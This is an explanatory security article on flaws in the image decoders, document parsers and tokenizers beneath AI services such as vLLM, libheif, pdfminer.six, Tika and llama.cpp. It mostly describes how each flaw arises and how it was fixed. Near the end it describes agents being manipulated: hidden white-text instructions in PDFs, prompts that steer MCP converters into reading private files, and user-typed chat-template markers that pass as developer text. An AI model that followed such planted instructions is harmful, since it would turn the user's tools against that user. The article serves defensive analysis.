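In September 2023, a flaw in libwebp, the usual library for Google's WebP images, forced two of the packages AI developers use most, Pillow and OpenCV's Python package, to issue new versions. Neither had a mistake in its own code, but both bundled copies of libwebp. The flaw, CVE-2023-4863, was a heap buffer overflow, an out-of-bounds write in the memory that a program requests while it runs. Pillow's *10.0.1* release notes list wheels (prebuilt packages) with a repaired libwebp, and OSV's *PYSEC-2023-175* (2023) lists the wheels of all earlier versions as vulnerable. OpenCV's Python package included the fix in version 4.8.1.78.

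Updating the operating system did not protect programs that used the copy bundled with Pillow. The maintainers of Synapse, a chat server unrelated to AI, learned this after issuing one security update for the flaw, then released a second that required Pillow 10.0.1.

Warnings about the bundled copies also appeared at different times in different databases. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-183* (2023), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source packages, covered OpenCV's package on 29 September 2023. GitLab's *GHSA-qr4w-53vh-m672* (2024), the corresponding entry in another database, is dated 30 August 2024. A company whose scanning tool relied on GitLab's entry could have run the vulnerable package for eleven months after the fix without an alert.

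Microsoft's red team found the same problem of old copies in a video-processing AI service, which used an outdated version of FFmpeg. The testers needed only to upload a file to reach the outdated code, and the service's response gave them details of internal resources. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the attacker simply as an adversarial user. They class the result as unauthorised privilege escalation because the service could reach parts of the network that its users could not.

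A video library can make network requests because some video formats are playlists, which contain little more than the addresses of the pieces to play. The flaw didn't corrupt memory, so neither address randomisation nor a decoder written in a memory-safe language would have stopped it. Cutting off the decoder's network access, as the developers did, would have stopped it. Bullwinkel and colleagues name neither the product nor the FFmpeg version. Their case shows that a stranger's video reached a flawed decoder in one AI service, but not how many other services had the same fault.

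### A score of 9.8 that applies only to video models

On 2 February 2026 vLLM's developers disclosed CVE-2026-22778, which let an attacker take over an inference server by sending it a link to a malicious video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes it as a chain of two flaws, one that leaked a memory address and one that overwrote memory.

The disclosure came from an error message that Pillow raised when someone sent an invalid image. vLLM returned the message to the sender, including an address in the server's memory. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) estimates that this leak cut the guesses needed to defeat address randomisation from 4 billion to about 8. Since 4 billion is roughly 2³² and 8 is 2³, the leak revealed about 29 of the 32 random bits that protected the server. A wrong guess will usually crash the program, so billions of guesses are impractical, but eight may be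 feasible against a server that restarts itself.

vLLM read video with OpenCV, whose package included a copy of FFmpeg, and the memory corruption came from a heap overflow in FFmpeg's JPEG 2000 decoder. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778*, the overflow is a separate flaw that already had its own number, CVE-2025-9951. The most dangerous mistake was therefore two libraries below vLLM, in support for a format that most vLLM operators had probably never used.

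The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.8.3 until version 0.14.1, which fixed it. By default, a vLLM server did not require a login. Setting an access key did not protect it, because one of the server's routes processed requests before checking the key. Many servers were unaffected, however, because according to GitLab, "Deployments not serving a video model are not affected."

The score takes no account of that condition. Version 3.1 of CVSS calculates a base score from two parts. For a flaw like this one, whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the impact part is

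6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

where 0.56 is the weight for a "high" loss, applied once each to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other part, exploitability, multiplies four weights, for an attack that works over a network, has low complexity, needs no privileges and needs no action by a user:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. The formula doesn't account for whether a server runs a video model. The score was accurate for companies that let the public submit videos, but a company that uses vLLM only for text can have the same 9.8 on its list of outstanding flaws without being exposed.

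If a public application passes its users' video links to a vLLM server on a private network, strangers can reach the decoder without connecting to the server directly. To assess this exposure, the operator has to trace how files reach the decoder rather than check which machines accept outside connections.

Bundling also delayed the repair for customers of Red Hat, which sells several AI products that include vLLM. Red Hat rated the flaw critical and offered no workaround that met its own standards for ease of use and stability, so its customers had to wait for corrected packages. NVD's change history shows that on 29 June 2026, almost five months after the disclosure, Red Hat was still adding notices about corrections and had just added version 3.3 of its AI Inference Server to the list of affected products.

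### libheif in 2026

The vLLM case depended on one unlucky combination of libraries. libheif had a series of separate flaws, and their repair history makes it hard to tell which installations were safe at any given time.

| Flaw | What libheif does wrong | Score | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-3949 | Reads past a buffer while handling VVC, a recent video codec | 3.3 | 1.22.0, after a faulty repair |
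| CVE-2026-32741 | Copies more data into a buffer than it can hold | 7.1 | 1.22.0 |
| CVE-2026-32882 | Reads past the transparency data of an overlaid picture | 7.1 | 1.22.0 |
| CVE-2026-47247 | Puts pieces of the program's memory into the decoded picture | 7.5 | 1.22.0 |
| CVE-2026-84383 | Writes past a buffer while resizing transparency data | 9.8 | 1.23.2 |

NVD's *CVE-2026-32882* (2026) describes a flaw in how libheif placed one picture over another. The library used measurements from the colour data to read the transparency data, even when the two were stored differently. It could then read more than 3,000 bytes too far, even in a small picture. This usually caused a crash, but the extra bytes could also end up in the finished picture, where someone might recover them.

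CVE-2026-47247 made that kind of leak more practical. *JLSEC-2026-1096*, an advisory from the maintainers of the Julia programming language, explains how two bugs together exposed a server's memory as visible pixels. Many websites convert uploaded photographs to ordinary JPEGs and publish them. An attacker could upload a malicious picture, download the converted version and recover other people's data from its colours. The leaked memory could also contain addresses that defeat randomisation, like those in vLLM's error message.

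This leak would be less useful against an inference server that only converts pixels into numbers for a model, because the attacker never gets the picture back. A chat application that generates previews of uploaded photos could be exposed, since the preview is a converted picture that the user can download.

The corrected version, libheif 1.22.0, was available by 19 May 2026, but Rapid7, a security company, dates Ubuntu's notice for CVE-2026-47247 to 2 July and Amazon Linux's to 21 July. An administrator who relied on normal system updates would have waited at least six weeks for the fix on Ubuntu and nine on Amazon Linux.

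GCVE's *CVE-2026-3949* (2026) records a read past the end of a buffer, gives it a low severity score of 3.3 and states that an attacker has to act locally. The developers added a size check, but according to Julia's *JLSEC-2026-1097*, the check contained an integer overflow, so an extreme enough size passed it and still caused the out-of-bounds read. The developers had closed the report without testing that case. The advisory scores the faulty fix at 6.8, about twice the original score, though the two scores come from different versions of CVSS and are only roughly comparable.

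The two flaws have essentially the same effect, but the public descriptions differ over who can cause it. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in libheif* describes a remote attacker who sends a file to someone who opens it. GCVE's label of "local" makes sense for a desktop program, where nothing happens until a person opens the file. But if a server opens every upload automatically, anyone on the internet could exploit a flaw labelled local. However, according to Cybersecurity Help, only copies of libheif built with VVC support are vulnerable.

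Version 1.22.0 of libheif fixed the May flaws but introduced a more serious one. Intruder's *CVE-2026-84383* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write present from 1.22.0 until 1.23.2. The flaw has the same CVSS ratings as the vLLM chain, and therefore the same 9.8 score, although libheif is in far more kinds of software and exploiting it doesn't require a video model.

Upgrading libheif to fix one flaw could expose a system to another. Debian, a Linux distribution on which many server packages are built, usually keeps an old version of a library and copies security fixes into it, which is called backporting. Debian's *CVE-2026-32882* page showed at one point in 2026 that Debian 13 had received a backported fix, while Debian 11 and 12 remained vulnerable. Debian's development branch had moved to libheif 1.23.1, which the page lists as fixed. That version does fix CVE-2026-32882, but it is in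 the range affected by CVE-2026-84383, and Debian 13's older version is not.

### HEIF Heist

How much these flaws matter depends on how often strangers' pictures reach libheif. Hacktron, a company that uses AI models to help look for security flaws, set out to find out. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how the project began in July 2026 with Discourse, a popular program for running online forums.

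Discourse normally inspected uploaded images with a small tool called FastImage. FastImage did not support HEIF, a less common format, so Discourse sent HEIC and HEIF files to ImageMagick, a more complicated general conversion program that opened them with libheif. The researchers found a flaw in the copy of libheif that Discourse shipped and used it to run code on OpenAI's community forum, from which they eventually reached the company's private source code.

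CVE-2026-32882, which the journalist Cornelißen (2026) identifies as the flaw in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, can't be the full explanation. NVD describes it as a read, which can leak memory but not change it, whereas rootxharsh and colleagues report that they could also write to memory. They also found that libheif's developers had changed the vulnerable code a year earlier without documenting the change as a security fix. A distribution that backports only changes marked as security fixes would miss such a change.

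Discourse had a fix ready within two days and put its image processing in a sandbox. People who run their own forums had to rebuild the installation from the command line, because updating through Discourse's web page might not replace the underlying system software, which included the old libheif.

The team then looked for libheif elsewhere. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* lists what its researchers say the flaws would have let them do:

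| Product | Result reported by Hacktron | Login needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discourse, including OpenAI's forum | Running code on the server | Yes |
| Next.js, a framework for building websites | Running code on the server | No |
| GitHub Enterprise | Running code on the server | Yes |
| Slack | Running code and leaking files | Not stated |
| Meta's main products | Running code through an image upload | Not stated |
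| An unnamed service | Leaking users' tokens and cloud access tokens | Not stated |

rootxharsh and colleagues also mention Ruby on Rails, Astro and Gatsby, which are further tools for building websites. Few of the developers concerned would have chosen libheif deliberately. Hacktron found that it usually arrived inside something else, such as ImageMagick, an image library called Sharp, or the standard packages of a Linux distribution.

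The evidence is better for Next.js, whose developers confirmed the case, than for GitHub Enterprise. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-19118* confirms that an attacker could run code on GitHub Enterprise, but it doesn't mention libheif and describes a different flaw, in which the server checked an upload and then used it after it might have changed. The attacker needed permission to write to a repository and had to time several uploads precisely. Hacktron's attack may have combined this flaw with an image flaw, but the public entry doesn't establish that.

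Hacktron also reports that the attacks were difficult. An attacker has to know which version of libheif the target uses and prepare a file for that version, and some of the team's attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads. A service that limits uploads, or whose staff investigate when a decoder crashes hundreds of times, might stop such an attack. Others have since reproduced this type of attack on more software. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *WordPress HEIC Attack Can Trigger Remote Code Execution*, reports a demonstration against WordPress, the most widely used program for running websites, on servers with vulnerable image software.

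None of the products Hacktron names is an inference server, which limits what the survey can show about AI. vLLM opens images with Pillow, and a default installation of Pillow does not use libheif, even for AVIF. Exposure is more likely in the application in front of the model, which has to convert iPhone photos if the company wants to accept them, or in the company's other websites.

### Crashes, exhausted memory and misread pictures

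An attacker who only wants to stop a service needs much less than one who wants to control it. By default, Pillow refuses to open a picture of more than 178,956,970 pixels, so that one file can't use up a server's memory. With three bytes per pixel, the largest permitted picture takes up

178,956,970 × 3 = 536,870,910 bytes

or about half a gigabyte. A picture measuring 100,000 pixels on each side would need 30 gigabytes, though its compressed file could be small if most of it were one colour.

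*vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) explains how that protection failed in vLLM. Pillow stores its pixel limit as one setting for the whole program. The component that prepares images for Nemotron-VL, a family of NVIDIA models that handle images, changed that setting when it started, which let vLLM reserve memory without limit. Anyone who could send the server an image could make it run out of memory without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2026-116177, has a score of 7.5 and affects versions 0.10.2 through 0.24.x. vLLM's developers fixed it in version 0.25.0 in October 2026.

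Exposure again depended on the choice of model, because the setting changes only when the server loads that component. Ferris thinks the score of 7.5 understates the danger to exposed servers, and it may, because vLLM tends to run on expensive graphics hardware, where a restart takes longer than on an ordinary web server and may destroy work in progress. The score for CVE-2026-22778, by contrast, overstates the danger to servers that don't handle video.

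Limiting the size of each image does not stop every harmful input. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5497* describes a request that contains an enormous number of video frames. vLLM did not limit how many frames it would unpack, so even small frames could together exhaust the memory. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026) describes a crash caused by a single-pixel image on servers running the Idefics3 family of vision models. The code got the image's dimensions wrong and produced an array of the wrong shape. Nothing handled the resulting error, so the entire server shut down.

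The mistakes in these two cases and the Nemotron-VL case were in vLLM's own Python code. Python's memory access checks don't stop a program from allocating too much memory or crashing when something unexpected happens.

Some flaws leave the server running but give the model the wrong picture. NVD's *CVE-2026-12491* (2026) describes how vLLM mishandled the data in an image file that specifies orientation and transparency. The model might receive a sideways picture, or one in which transparent areas had acquired visible content. This resembles the mismatch that Xiao and colleagues noticed between image viewers and AI frameworks. The harm comes from how the model responds to the picture, and it may be greater with an agent, which can act on a picture that its owner never saw in that form.

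### Same version, different exposure

The Next.js case shows most clearly that a product's name and version number don't determine who is at risk. Next.js can shrink images before sending them to visitors, and it does this with Sharp, which contains libheif. Story, Rahal and Silbermann (2026) reported in *August 2026 Security Release* that a malicious AVIF image could let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. Sharp did not yet include a corrected libheif, so they released a version of Next.js that stopped processing AVIF images.

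Operators who ran that vulnerable version of Next.js on their own servers and let it process AVIF images from untrusted sources had to update. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, protected the sites it hosts by turning off AVIF processing on its servers, which now pass the images to the visitor's browser to decode. Netlify's *Security Update* (2026) explains that sites hosted there were never exposed to the image flaw because they do not run the affected part of Next.js. A scanner that only compared version numbers would have flagged all three groups.

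Nobody has published a comparable breakdown for AI services. The vLLM advisory shows that an attack was possible under stated conditions, but estimating the real exposure would require knowing how many vulnerable servers ran a video model and accepted files from outsiders. Hacktron's results can't be used to calculate a rate either, because the team chose prominent targets and lists its successes without saying how many products it failed to break into.

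Microsoft's testers and Hacktron's researchers reached decoders deep inside products through normal upload features, which weakens the common reassurance that such decoders are too obscure for an attacker to reach. Operators who know about these routes can close them with little effort by refusing formats they don't need, as Vercel did within its own service.

In all these examples, the attacker delivered the file by uploading it or sending a link to it. But an agent that browses the web also downloads pictures that nobody sent it, from pages it chose while working on a task. If it opens them with a vulnerable decoder, someone could attack that decoder by placing a malicious picture on a page the agent is likely to visit. Restricting uploads would not prevent this, so the operator would have to limit the formats that the agent's own tools open or isolate the decoder they use.

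## PDF and document parsers

An agent that browses the web or reads email downloads documents as well as pictures, and a document usually passes through more software than a picture does. To read one email, a parser may have to unpack an attached Word file and then decode the photographs inside it. The flaws also differ from those in image decoders, because many popular document libraries are written in Python or Java, which check memory access. Few of the flaws that these libraries' maintainers reported in 2025 and 2026 involve memory corruption. Many instead let the sender of a document control which other files the parser opens. Others keep the parser running until the machine runs out of memory or processor time.

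### How documents become text

Developers have four common ways to prepare a document for a model, and they often combine them.

| Method | What the model receives | Software that does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text extraction | The characters stored in the file, including any that a human reader would not see | pdfminer.six, pypdf, Apache Tika |
| Page rendering | A picture of each page | PyMuPDF, Poppler |
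| Optical character recognition | Text that software recognises in a scan or photograph | Tesseract, EasyOCR |
| Conversion to Markdown | Plain text with simple marks for headings, lists and tables | MarkItDown, Docling |

A retrieval system, which looks up passages in a company's documents to help a model answer questions, processes those documents in advance. In the usual sequence, described in *DESTRUCTURED* (Attias, 2026), software extracts the text, splits it into chunks, converts each chunk into numbers that represent its meaning, and stores them in a searchable database. The parser therefore opens every file in the collection, while the model receives only the chunks that match someone's question.

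A PDF is organized much like a folder of small files. Each page is a list of drawing commands that place shapes from a font at particular positions. The file may need a separate table that maps each shape to a letter, and without it software can draw the page but can't reliably extract its text. A PDF can also contain photographs, forms, bookmarks, XML metadata and complete attached files, and each part can have several layers of compression. An index records where each part begins. Many real PDFs have damaged indexes, so parsers include extra code that tries to reconstruct them.

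Each part of a PDF needs its own parsing code, which can have flaws. Corgea, a security company, lists advisories for pypdf that involve fonts, images, form fields, bookmarks, page labels, embedded files, metadata, encryption and the index.

### pdfminer.six and its font tables

pdfminer.six is a Python library that extracts text from PDFs. Chinese, Japanese and Korean fonts have thousands of characters, so a PDF that uses one often refers by name to a standard table, called a CMap, that links the codes in the document to the font's characters. pdfminer.six came with a folder of these tables. Its developers had stored them as pickles, the Python files that can run code when a program loads them.

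The pdfminer.six library took the table's name from the PDF and loaded the file with that name without checking that the file was in its own folder. According to CVE's *pdfminer.six vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted PDF Input* (2025), a malicious PDF could therefore make the library load a pickle from somewhere else and run the code inside it. This flaw, CVE-2025-64512, combines path traversal with unsafe deserialization. It has a score of 8.6, and the developers fixed it in version 20251107.

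The PDF supplies only the name of the pickle, so the pickle itself must already be somewhere the machine can reach, and the attacker must know that location when preparing the PDF. In OSV's *GHSA-wf5f-4jwr-ppcp* (2025), the maintainers write that this would often make an attack on Linux or macOS difficult or impossible. The exceptions they give are attackers who can already write files to a known place and systems that collect incoming PDFs from a known place, such as a shared network folder. Windows is easier to attack because a Windows file path can refer to another computer, so the attacker could keep the pickle on their own machine.

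Most AI services run on Linux, where the attack is harder. But an agent that saves every attachment to the same folder in every installation comes close to the first exception. The score doesn't reflect any of this because it rates the attack's complexity as low on every operating system.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-70559* (2026) attributes a second flaw to an incomplete patch for the first. After the patch, pdfminer.six still loaded pickles from a list of folders that the operator could change. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1761* (2026), a user with few privileges who could write to one of those folders could leave a malicious pickle there for a more privileged program to load. This requires even more access than the first flaw, since the file must be in a folder that the library already searches. The second flaw is therefore less of a concern for most agents.

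The first patch had tried to control which pickles the library loaded. The lasting fix came in version 20251230, when the developers replaced the pickles with JSON, a text format that holds only data, according to Debian's *CVE-2025-70559*. In May 2026, more than four months later, Debian's page still listed the packages for Debian 12 and 13 as vulnerable, although the older Debian 11 had a corrected package.

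BabelDOC, a tool that translates PDFs, had the same flaw because its developers had copied pdfminer's code into it. Updating pdfminer.six therefore did not protect BabelDOC users, just as updating the operating system's libwebp had not protected Pillow users. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2389* also describes nearly the same conditions for an attack. The attacker needs a pickle file in a predictable place and a victim who processes the PDF.

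While preparing the patch, BabelDOC's maintainer found a second way for a PDF to reach the faulty code, which the original report had missed. Version 0.6.3 still uses pickle files but loads one only if its name is on a fixed list, it is in BabelDOC's own folder, and its size and cryptographic hash (a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents) match the recorded values. The program checks the hash before it decompresses the file, so an altered pickle never reaches the code that could run it.

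The maintainer also lowered BabelDOC's score from 8.6 to 7.8 by changing its CVSS rating for scope, which records whether an attack crosses from one security authority into another. BabelDOC runs with the permissions of whoever started it and enforces no security boundary of its own, so the maintainer reasoned that malicious code inside it doesn't cross one. The same argument would apply to pdfminer.six, which still has the higher score. The scores differ because the scoring rules were read differently, and the danger is much the same.

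### Apache Tika

Apache Tika, a Java library that recognises and extracts text from many file formats, had a flaw that an attacker could exploit with a PDF alone. Some PDFs contain forms in an XML format called XFA. When Tika read such a form, it filled in XML external entities, which are placeholders whose contents come from another file or address. Apache Tika's *Security* page credits Paras Jain and Yakov Shafranovich of Amazon with reporting the flaw, CVE-2025-54988.

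According to Apache's page, flaws of this kind give attackers access to data on the system. BeyondMachines adds that the attack could trigger requests to internal or outside servers. To steal a file, the attacker still needs a way to receive its contents. An AI service may provide one, because it passes the extracted text to a model. If a user uploads a malicious PDF and asks for a summary, the text that the model summarises could include the private file.

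In December 2025, Apache announced a second number, CVE-2025-66516, for what it said was the same vulnerability. Allison (2025) gives two reasons for the new number in *CVE-2025-66516*. First, the original advisory named Tika's PDF module, through which an attacker reached the flaw, but the faulty code was in tika-core. Anyone who had updated only the PDF module was still vulnerable until they also installed tika-core 3.2.2 or later. Second, the original advisory did not mention that in Tika 1.x the PDF parser belonged to a third package, tika-parsers. A company that searched its systems for the package named in the original advisory could have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

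The second CVE entry has the maximum severity score of 10.0. CVE's *Apache Tika core, Apache Tika parsers, Apache Tika PDF parser module* (2025) includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that a demonstration of the attack existed but that attackers could not automate it. Apache also lists external entity flaws from 2016 that affected Tika up to version 1.12. The 2025 flaw affects versions from 1.13, the next release, onward.

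Some products couldn't easily upgrade Tika. Apache Sling, a framework for building websites, still shipped Tika 1.28.5 in its starter package, and its developers described the move to Tika 3 as a long-term task. In the meantime, they added a component that forces safe settings on every XML parser in the program, which blocks this attack without changing Tika.

Security Affairs' *Maximum-severity XXE vulnerability discovered in Apache Tika* lists the search engines Solr and Elasticsearch and document import pipelines among the systems that use the library. Several toolkits for building applications on language models, including Haystack, LangChain4j and Spring AI, also offer Tika as a document reader. Tika is optional in each, so developers using them have to check whether their application loads it and which version of tika-core it runs.

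### Other parsers, by consequence

An attacker gains most from running code on the target machine. Attias, of the security company Cyera, found a way to do this through Unstructured, a library that prepares documents for AI systems. When Unstructured opened a saved Outlook email, it wrote each attachment to a temporary folder under the name given in the email. It did not check the name for path traversal, so an attachment could overwrite files elsewhere on the machine, including files the system would later run. The flaw, CVE-2025-64712, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

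Attias stresses how widely developers use Unstructured. It has more than 4 million downloads a month, the chat program Open WebUI uses it by default, and two popular toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex, can call it. An attacker could not necessarily reach all of these systems, because the application must have attachment processing switched on, according to Corgea's *Unstructured has Path Traversal via Malicious MSG Attachment*. A service that accepts only PDFs should never run the attachment-processing code.

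Unstructured's developers released a fix on 7 November 2025, nine days after Attias reported the flaw. They waited until 3 February 2026 to publish the CVE record so that large customers could upgrade first. Other users could install the fix during those 88 days but had no public warning that they needed it. CISA's assessment in the CVE record, made the day after publication, lists no exploitation.

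Code execution flaws in Docling, another library that converts documents for AI systems, depend on less common setups. CVE (2026) describes a flaw in its core package that matters only if an application loads untrusted files in YAML, a text format for structured data, and uses a version of the PyYAML library before 5.4. The underlying PyYAML flaw already had a CVE number from 2020. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Docling package* lists a flaw in how Docling draws diagrams from LaTeX, the typesetting language that scientists use. A document could run commands through this flaw only if the developer had chosen an optional drawing engine and separately allowed that engine to run commands.

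Flaws that disclose files are often easier to exploit. One of the 14 Docling advisories that GitLab lists for 2026 concerns OpenDocument files, the format that LibreOffice uses. Such a file could give a path on the server's disk as the source of a picture, and Docling would read whatever was there. Docling has settings that control whether documents may fetch local files, but the code that handled OpenDocument files ignored them, so a server was exposed even if its operator had blocked local fetches.

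Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-44022* (2026) describes a LaTeX flaw that could leak private files into the converted text. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-44020* (2026) covers external entities in Docling's reader for US patents. Most operators probably don't know that their document converter reads patent files. GitLab's *CVE-2025-6984* (2025) reports a similar mistake in LangChain's loader for notes exported from Evernote, and GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langchain-Text-Splitters package* reports another in a LangChain component that splits web pages into sections.

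Requests to internal systems have been hard to prevent completely. LangChain's web crawler checked that the first address it visited was public, but followed redirects without checking where they led. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Langchain/Community package* records this as a way around an earlier fix for the same problem. Docling had a related flaw. It looked up a site's address once to approve it and again to connect, and the two answers could differ. This affects only installations that let documents fetch remote content. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-44023* (2026) likewise applies to applications that accept web addresses from strangers.

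Developers sometimes disagree that there is a flaw. Microsoft's MarkItDown converts documents to Markdown, and an agent can use it through a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* reports that this server fetched any address it received, including internal ones. OX Security also used it to read local files. Its *MCP Security Alert* reports Microsoft's reply that the server was "working as designed" and had the same privileges as the user who started it. That answer is reasonable when people convert their own files, but weaker when an agent picks the address after reading a stranger's document, because the stranger may have influenced what the server fetches with the user's privileges.

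Resource exhaustion is by far the most common consequence of flaws in pypdf, a PDF library written entirely in Python. Corgea's list, which runs to November 2026, contains 67 distinct CVE numbers for pypdf, 61 of them from 2026. Nearly all describe endless loops, long running times or excessive memory use. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59936* (2026) describes a typical case from July, in which an image with no end marker sent the library into an endless loop during text extraction. Several entries are follow-ups to earlier fixes. Three CVE numbers cover oversized versions of the table that translates a font's codes into letters.

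pypdf looks worse than Tika in these figures partly because the two projects count vulnerabilities differently. Apache Tika's *Security Model* explains that Apache treats a crash or memory exhaustion caused by a document as a bug, not a vulnerability, when a developer runs Tika inside their own program. Apache counts such a failure as a vulnerability only if the document defeats the limits of Tika's sandbox, which parses files in separate processes and restarts any that fail. Under that policy, most of pypdf's 61 flaws from 2026 would probably not have received a vulnerability number.

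### A parser flaw compared with hidden text

Document parsers are arguably the most exposed conventional software in an agent that reads files from strangers. They often handle many formats, the sender chooses the format, and some parsers also open whatever is embedded in the file. Apache's developers advise users to assume that a hostile file may crash, hang or take over the process that parses it.

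The model is at least as exposed as the parser, because it receives the extracted text along with other input. Even a parser that works perfectly will pass hostile text to the model, because its job is to reproduce what the document contains. Apache Tika's developers explicitly say that dealing with hostile content in the extracted text is the user's responsibility.

Suppose a company's agent reads PDF invoices and can also search the company's accounts and send email. An attacker could send it a PDF that exploits one of the parser flaws above, or one that hides an instruction in white text on a white page.

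| | pdfminer.six flaw | Tika flaw | Hidden instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software the target must run | A version before 20251107 | tika-core before 3.2.2 | Any software that extracts invisible text |
| What else the attack needs | A malicious pickle in a place the attacker can predict | A way to receive the stolen data | A model that reads the instruction and follows it |
| What the attacker can do | Run code with the parser's privileges | Read files and send requests from the server | Use the agent's tools |
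| What stops it | An update | An update or safe XML settings | Limits on the tools, or a model that refuses |

To carry out the parser attacks, an attacker must find out or guess which library and version the company uses, and in the pdfminer.six case must also get a second file into place. If these conditions are met, the attack should work every time, whatever model the company uses. Someone who writes a hidden instruction needs to know much less about the target but, as Anthropic's tests showed, can't be sure of the result.

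The damage from a parser attack depends partly on where the parser runs. If it shares a process with the agent, the attacker's code could read any file or password available to the agent, including ones the agent's tools would never expose.

How the company converts its documents affects both risks. If it renders each page as an image and discards the stored text, white text on a white background disappears before the model sees the page. But rendering requires software that draws fonts and decodes images, often written in C or C++, where memory-safety flaws are more likely. Extracting text with a Python library avoids much of that code but passes the invisible sentence to the model. The company could compare the extracted text with the text visible on the rendered page, but it would then run both kinds of software on every hostile file.

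Some attacks use a hidden instruction to reach a conventional flaw. The MCP server mcp-markdownify-server, which converts web pages and files to Markdown for agents, had two such flaws in 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) describes how a crafted prompt could make the server request addresses the attacker chose and return the responses. GitLab's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025) describes a prompt that made the server read private files from its own disk. The attacker doesn't need a malformed document or direct access to the converter, because the agent calls it for them. Developers can prevent both attacks with ordinary code that restricts the converter to public addresses and files in a single folder.

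## Tokenizers and chat templates

After a parser extracts a document's text, a chat template combines it with the rest of the conversation, and a tokenizer turns the result into numbers for the model. Both are ordinary software, and because every text request goes through a tokenizer and most chat requests go through a template, a serious flaw in either could expose almost any service built on a language model. The flaws researchers have reported, however, are narrower. Those a prompt can trigger require an enormous input or an optional setting, and those that most reliably give an attacker control arrive inside a model file.

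### From a conversation to a list of numbers

A tokenizer works from a vocabulary, which is a numbered list of text fragments. Common words usually have their own entries, while the tokenizer builds rarer words from pieces. With an invented vocabulary, "The invoice is unpaid." could become six units:

| Fragment | The | invoice | is | un | paid | . |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 512 | 20418 | 87 | 340 | 6021 | 9 |

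When the model answers, the tokenizer uses the same list in reverse to turn the model's numbers back into text.

An application stores a conversation as separate messages, but developers train a chat model on conversations written as one continuous text, with special markers that show where each turn begins and who is speaking. Different models use different markers, so a short script called the chat template arranges the messages in the format a particular model learned. Suppose a developer's instruction is "Answer briefly" and a user asks "Is the invoice paid?" The template writes a marker that opens the developer's turn, then the instruction, then a closing marker. It does the same for the user's question and ends with a marker that opens the model's answer.

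The markers have their own numbers in the vocabulary. If the tokenizer also recognises a marker that a user has typed into a message, the user can make their words look like the developer's. The model is then misled partly because ordinary software mislabelled the text, so the problem is partly a conventional flaw and partly a matter of model behaviour.

An attacker can reach the tokenizer and template code through the prompt, which any user controls, or through the vocabulary and template, which come with the model file. A prompt gives an attacker less choice over which code runs than an image upload does, because the operator's model determines the tokenizer.

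### Flaws that a prompt can reach

In June 2025 the developers of llama.cpp, a C++ program for running models, fixed a flaw that an extremely long prompt could trigger. According to *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026), Ollama, LM Studio and hundreds of smaller projects build on llama.cpp, so a mistake in its tokenizer can affect many other programs.

The flaw, CVE-2025-52566, was in a check that the tokenizer made before copying its results into a buffer. The program held the number of tokens as an unsigned 64-bit number, which can't be negative, but the check converted it to a signed 32-bit number, which can. The largest value that fits in the signed number is 2,147,483,647. One token more, and the count wraps around:

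2,147,483,648 − 4,294,967,296 = −2,147,483,648

A negative count is smaller than any buffer size, so the check passed. The tokenizer then copied all the tokens and wrote past the end of the buffer.

The llama.cpp advisory calls this "pretty dangerous" because all prompts, messages and templates pass through the faulty function. It adds that the danger is smaller in practice because in most cases the program first copies the messages into another buffer, and the C++ standard library doesn't allow one that large. This protection was incomplete, because llama.cpp's newer template code doesn't use that buffer.

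The attacker would also have to send more than 2 GB of text, since a tokenizer produces at most about one token per byte. At four bytes per token, the resulting list would take up a further 8.6 GB of memory. A model's limit on prompt length might not stop this, since a server usually has to tokenize a prompt to count its tokens. But a server that rejects requests larger than a few megabytes would never pass such a prompt to the tokenizer.

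The researchers demonstrated the overflow on a command-line program, where the person typing the prompt normally owns the computer. MITRE's record, *llama.cpp tokenizer signed vs. unsigned heap overflow* (2025), therefore rates the attack as local and scores it 8.6. The National Vulnerability Database rated the same flaw as reachable over a network (CIRCL, 2025). As with the libheif flaw labelled local, the right rating depends on whether strangers can submit the input. The fix, llama.cpp's *vocab : prevent tokenizer overflow*, makes the tokenizer return an error when the text is too large.

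While testing the overflow, the researchers ran into a different bug in how llama.cpp splits text. Many tokenizers first cut text into words using a regular expression, which is a compact pattern for matching text. Some patterns can take an extremely long time to fail. Suppose a pattern looks for one or more groups of letters followed by a full stop, and each group can be of any length. A string of n letters can be divided into groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. If the full stop is missing, a simple matching program may try every division before it gives up. For 30 letters, that means

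2²⁹ = 536,870,912 attempts

and each additional letter doubles the number. An attacker can therefore tie up a processor with a short message, an attack known as regular-expression denial of service. Developers can prevent it by rewriting the pattern, limiting the length of the text, or using a matching program whose running time grows only in proportion to the input.

In llama.cpp the bug caused a crash instead of a delay, because the matching code called itself repeatedly until it exhausted the call stack. With the most common type of tokenizer, this crash stopped the program before the overflow could occur, so an attacker who could send prompts but not choose the model would often have achieved only a crash. The June 2025 fix also addressed this bug.

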